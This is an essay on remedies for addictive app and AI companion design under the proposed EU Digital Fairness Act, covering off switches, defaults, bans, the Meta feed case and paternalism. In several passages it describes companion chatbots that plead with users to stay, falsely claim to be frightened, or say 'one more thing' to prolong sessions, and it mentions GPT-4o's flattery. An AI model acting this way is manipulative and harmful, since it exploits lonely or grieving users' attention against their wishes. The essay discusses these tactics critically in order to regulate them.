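Suppose a hold-out test shows that autoplay makes the nurse sleep less. The provider could give her a button to turn it off, keep it off unless she turns it on, or remove it for everyone, including the neighbour who enjoys it on holiday. The table compares these and other remedies. Most of the evidence measures time spent, which is only a rough guide to whether people are better off.

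| Remedy | How it works | Evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | The user turns a feature off | 78% of people kept strict limits after researchers helped them set some | People never find the switch, or the app forgets their choice |
| Off by default | The feature stays off until the user turns it on | People often keep whatever setting they start with | The provider nags people to turn it on |
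| Ban on named tactics | The provider removes the tactic for everyone | People left up to 82 seconds sooner after a plain goodbye | The provider adopts a tactic that is not on the list |
| Break reminders and time limits | The app interrupts or stops a session | TikTok's prompt cut teenagers' use by 1.4%; self-set limits cut adults' use by 16% | People dismiss the prompt |
| Changed engagement objective | Ranking or training rewards something other than use | A chronological feed cut time on Facebook by about a fifth | The new target has its own side effects |
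| Duty to step in | The provider contacts or restricts a user who seems dependent | British gambling operators already have such a duty | Most flags can be wrong |

### What an off switch can do

Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act relies mainly on an off switch. The proposal treats loot boxes, which are paid random rewards in games, similarly. The Next Web reports that the proposal would ban them for under-18s, while adults would see the odds and could disable them.

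The best argument for leaving adults to choose is that they know things a regulator doesn't. Only the nurse can say whether a late night was worth it, and the housebound man may be glad he doesn't have to reach for the remote. ITIF complains that the Commission "conflates addiction with attention and engagement". A switch partly avoids that problem, because each user decides whether the feature is a nuisance. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, quotes Agustín Reyna of the consumer group BEUC, who calls the proposal a "much-needed tool" for controlling time and money spent online.

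Letting adults turn off a feature can work when they use the setting. In an experiment with 76 American Netflix users, Schaffner and colleagues found that those who turned off autoplay watched less each day and in shorter sessions. But the researchers had told them to turn it off. Without that instruction, a tired person may never find the setting.

### Off by default for everyone

The Commission considered requiring providers to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected this in its impact assessment, partly for fear of disrupting business models and consumer experience.

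The concern about business models is weak where the lost revenue comes from people who wanted to stop watching, since the remedy is supposed to reduce that viewing. The concern about consumer experience is more serious, but how serious depends on the feature.

In an invented example, a video app has a million adult users, and autoplay keeps 100,000 of them up 20 minutes longer than they want each night. If 10% of those 100,000 find an off switch and use it, the switch helps 10,000 people. If autoplay is off by default and 60% of the same group turn it on, the default helps 40,000. The extra 30,000 people save a total of 10,000 hours a night. If each of the other 900,000 users spends ten seconds turning autoplay on, they lose a total of 2,500 hours, once. Some people who would have liked autoplay will never turn it on, but they only have to tap for the next clip.

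Turning off personalised recommendations by default could make the app much worse for nearly everyone until they changed the setting, so an assessor should consider defaults feature by feature.

The public consultation showed some support for turning addictive features off by default, but how much is unclear. Stieffatre, in *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*, reports that 58% of respondents wanted these features off for everyone, with users free to turn them on. For minors' accounts the figure was 78%. Domínguez de Olazábal says the 58% refers only to respondents who supported EU action on addictive design. If so, the share of all respondents who wanted this default could be as low as 41%, since 70% wanted binding rules on addictive design. A summary by the law firm Slaughter and May seems to fit the lower figure. The 7,500 or so participants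 also chose to take part, so they may not represent European adults.

Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi fears that off switches will repeat the history of cookie banners. Companies made consent to tracking hard to navigate, and people's frustration then became an argument for weakening privacy law. The comparison is a useful warning about confusing settings, but it applies at least as well to opt-in settings. A provider whose autoplay is off by default has a reason to ask for permission every time someone opens the app, much as websites do with cookies.

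EDRi's position paper *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, 2026) offers a partial answer. Under its proposals, features that encourage people to spend time or money would be off until the user explicitly chooses them, with a single, clearly visible way to turn them off again. Choices that protect people would also be as prominent and as easy as the alternatives. An assessor can check ease by counting taps. If turning autoplay on takes one tap and turning it off takes five, the provider has not offered an equal choice.

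### A choice that has to last

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and to make the choice between feeds easy to reach. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over how easy and lasting that choice must be, because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section.

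On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta, reasoning that a user who has chosen a feed does not cancel that choice by looking at another part of the app. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's finding that making people choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy". The court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choices after they closed the app, and to make the option easy to reach on the pages where it was missing. Each day of non-compliance would cost Meta €100,000, up to a total of €5 million.

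Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. The appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of 2025, and Meta made the changes for most users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. About 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

On 10 March the appeal judges upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). The new maximum is still less than half an hour of Meta's revenue. The judges did not review the finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, because Meta had withdrawn its objections on that point. Meta still disagrees with the finding and plans to contest it in full proceedings. It has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. By late August, Meta seemed to be complying with every order, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf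 nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026).

The case concerned profiling rather than addictive features, and the order covers only Dutch users. But its reasoning also applies well to an off switch for such features. If the nurse turns autoplay off on Monday and finds it on again on Tuesday, she has to persuade herself to turn it off every night.

The courts left some weaknesses in place. The appeal judges accepted a small downward arrow beside the words "For You" as a clear enough route to the unprofiled feed. Bits of Freedom also complained that choosing that feed removed useful functions, but no court ruled on this because the group had not based a claim on it. A provider could similarly discourage people from using an off switch by making unrelated parts of the app worse for those who do.

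Compliance was also hard to check. Meta released the changes in stages and showed different designs to different groups, so Bits of Freedom often couldn't tell whether an old screen was a bug, an experiment or a breach. An assessor should test a switch on many accounts, over several weeks and after each update.

Fabbri asks whether people will use these controls now that they have them. In August 2025 the Commission was still looking for outside experts to help it find out how often users change their recommender settings.

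### Whether a switch could excuse manipulation

A provider could argue in its defence that a reasonably careful adult who disliked autoplay would have turned it off. This argument would not help with a design on the proposed blacklist, but under the general ban on manipulative interfaces, the provider could say that the off switch left people free to decide.

An assessor can test the defence by finding out why people leave the feature on. Suppose 3% of users who often override their time limits have turned autoplay off. The provider asks a random half of the rest, in the morning, whether they want autoplay that night. If 40% say no, leaving autoplay on was poor evidence that they wanted it, but the provider has a much better case if only 1% say no.

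Some tactics are wrong even when the user knows how to turn them off. If a companion falsely tells the widow that it will be frightened all night without her, it is misleading her even if a menu lets her turn off emotional farewells.

### Bans, breaks and new objectives

Banning a specific tactic protects people who never open the settings. Albert and colleagues want the blacklist to include addictive practices for users of every age. EDRi would ban tactics that always undermine autonomy and put other high-risk features on a "grey list", so that providers could use them only with strong justification. This division makes sense because hardly anyone would miss fake notifications, while many people like autoplay.

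Providers can replace a banned tactic with a new one. A companion barred from pleading with users to stay could instead say "one more thing", which kept people longer than pleading did. The proposal would let the Commission add digital designs to the blacklist without new legislation. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over the scope of that power. In the United States, a ban on particular messages to adults would face a free speech challenge.

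Break reminders restrict people less but often come at the wrong time. Several companion laws and proposals specify a reminder after two or three hours, which the nurse would never see because she watches for forty minutes, whereas a limit she set herself at noon would reach her. Self-set limits also cut use far more than TikTok's prompt did. The users and tools differed, but people may respond better to limits they choose in advance.

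Changing what a system optimizes for can affect tactics that nobody has named. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those who kept the ranked feed, but they also saw more political and untrustworthy content, so less use did not necessarily mean a better service. Replacing watch time with approval ratings has risks too, as the GPT-4o flattery episode showed.

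An assessor may do better to specify a result and let the provider choose the design. For example, the order could give the provider six months to halve the share of a volunteer panel who regularly stay 30 minutes past their chosen stopping time. The provider could do this by changing the ranking, the default or both. It should also have to show that people who wanted long sessions could still have them.

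### What a companion user can switch off

A feed's autoplay is separate from its videos, but a companion's plea to stay may be part of a character the user chose. Some companion features are still easy to separate from the character, such as unprompted notifications and rewards for daily use. Users could also turn off follow-up questions.

The provider could offer a setting that makes the companion accept goodbyes. The character could still be affectionate or even jealous during the conversation, but it would give a warm, plain farewell when the user clearly wants to leave. Few people would miss the pleas to stay, so the setting could be on by default, and an adult who wants clingy goodbyes could turn it off.

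The provider might implement this setting as a hidden instruction that the model may not always follow. The assessor should therefore repeat the scripted goodbyes with the setting on and off. If the setting only reduces pleas to stay from 30% of replies to 25%, it has very little effect.

Affection is much harder to switch off. If a provider removes a companion's warmth or its memory of the widow's husband, she may feel that the companion has become someone else.

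### When withdrawing a companion does harm

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. People who regarded their Replika chatbots as partners wrote that the chatbots had turned cold or become strangers, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted suicide prevention resources. De Freitas and colleagues later found that users who felt their companion had lost its identity tended to mourn it. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

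OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o. It removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users protested that they had lost a friend or confidant. Within days, OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. It withdrew GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

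Forum posts over-represent the most upset users, so neither episode shows how many people suffered lasting harm. The episodes also don't show that a provider must keep a companion for ever. Several lawsuits blame GPT-4o for deaths and breakdowns, and keeping it available could have harmed other people. But the users most attached to a companion are likely to be hurt most by its sudden removal, and they may be the people the remedy was meant to protect.

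An assessor should therefore ask for the smallest change that removes the tactic. If the problem is pleading, the provider can stop the pleas and leave the character's name, memories and manner alone. If the provider has to withdraw the whole companion, it should give users notice, a copy of their conversations and time to say goodbye. These precautions are sensible, but the evidence for them comes from complaints, not trials. Providers should set them aside in an emergency, for instance if a model has begun to encourage people to stop taking their medication.

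### A duty to step in

Unlike the remedies so far, a duty to step in requires deciding who is dependent, and a detector for a rare problem may be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. The first response should therefore be one that does no harm if the detector is wrong. For example, a companion could remind the widow that she has mentioned wanting to sleep earlier and offer to say goodnight at midnight, which she can refuse.

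Locking a user's account or calling her sister might drive her to an app that makes no checks, so steps taken without her consent make the most sense when her life is in immediate danger.

### When interference is paternalistic

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he knows the danger and still wants to cross, Mill would let him.

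Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is not voluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also permits overriding voluntary choices. Seat belt laws for adults are partly hard paternalism, and many people accept them because the burden is small and the benefit is large.

| Remedy | Does soft paternalism suffice? | When it becomes hard paternalism |
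|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Yes; it only adds an option | If the user cannot turn the feature back on |
| Off by default | Yes, if turning the feature on is easy | If the provider must make that difficult |
| Ban on named tactics | Yes, for tactics that bypass people's judgement | If it denies adults something they knowingly asked for |
| Reminders and limits | Yes, if people can dismiss or choose them | If everyone faces a compulsory limit |
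| Changed objective | Yes, if people can still choose long sessions | If nobody may have the feed they prefer |
| Duty to step in | Yes, for an offer of help or a crisis that impairs judgement | If the provider restricts a competent, contented user |

Most remedies an assessor might order therefore need only soft paternalism, and some are hardly paternalistic at all. A ban on false claims, like a law against fraud, restrains the provider from wronging the user.

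Soft paternalism is open to abuse because officials can describe any choice they dislike as involuntary. They might say that nobody would freely spend every evening with a chatbot, so the lonely man's choice cannot be free. Relying on evidence of people's own wishes guards against this. The nurse has given such evidence, but the lonely man has not, so capping his hours would be hard paternalism.

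That doesn't necessarily make a cap wrong, but it would need the kind of justification that seat-belt laws have, and the evidence is far too weak for that. The trials have found small average effects, some of them good, while a cap would take away something that matters to him every day. A company that declines to offer exclusive relationships differs from a state that forbids them, because he can look for another provider.

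### Whether the label demeans people

Some critics object to paternalism more because it insults people than because it limits their options. The philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that a paternalist acts on a negative judgement about someone's ability to run their own life. On this view, calling the widow vulnerable demeans her even if the remedy takes nothing away from her.

The objection is a good reason to prefer remedies that apply to everyone. If the companion lets every user say goodbye without trying to keep them talking, nobody has to label the widow vulnerable. Calling all adults structurally vulnerable need not insult them, because the complaint is about how the provider used its advantage, and failing to resist a system that has tested thousands of ways to hold people's attention is no sign of incompetence.

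Where a rule requires the label, an assessor can apply it to a situation and a tactic. For example, the assessor can find that recently bereaved people stay longer when an app pleads with them, without judging whether a widow who uses it can manage her money or raise her children. Refusing to make such findings would not spare her much, since the provider's software may already respond to her grief to keep her talking.

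A provider will find it hardest to avoid insulting a person when it singles her out. If it offers help privately and lets her decline, it treats her as able to judge whether she needs help. If it records that she seemed dependent, she should be able to see the record, challenge it and have it deleted.
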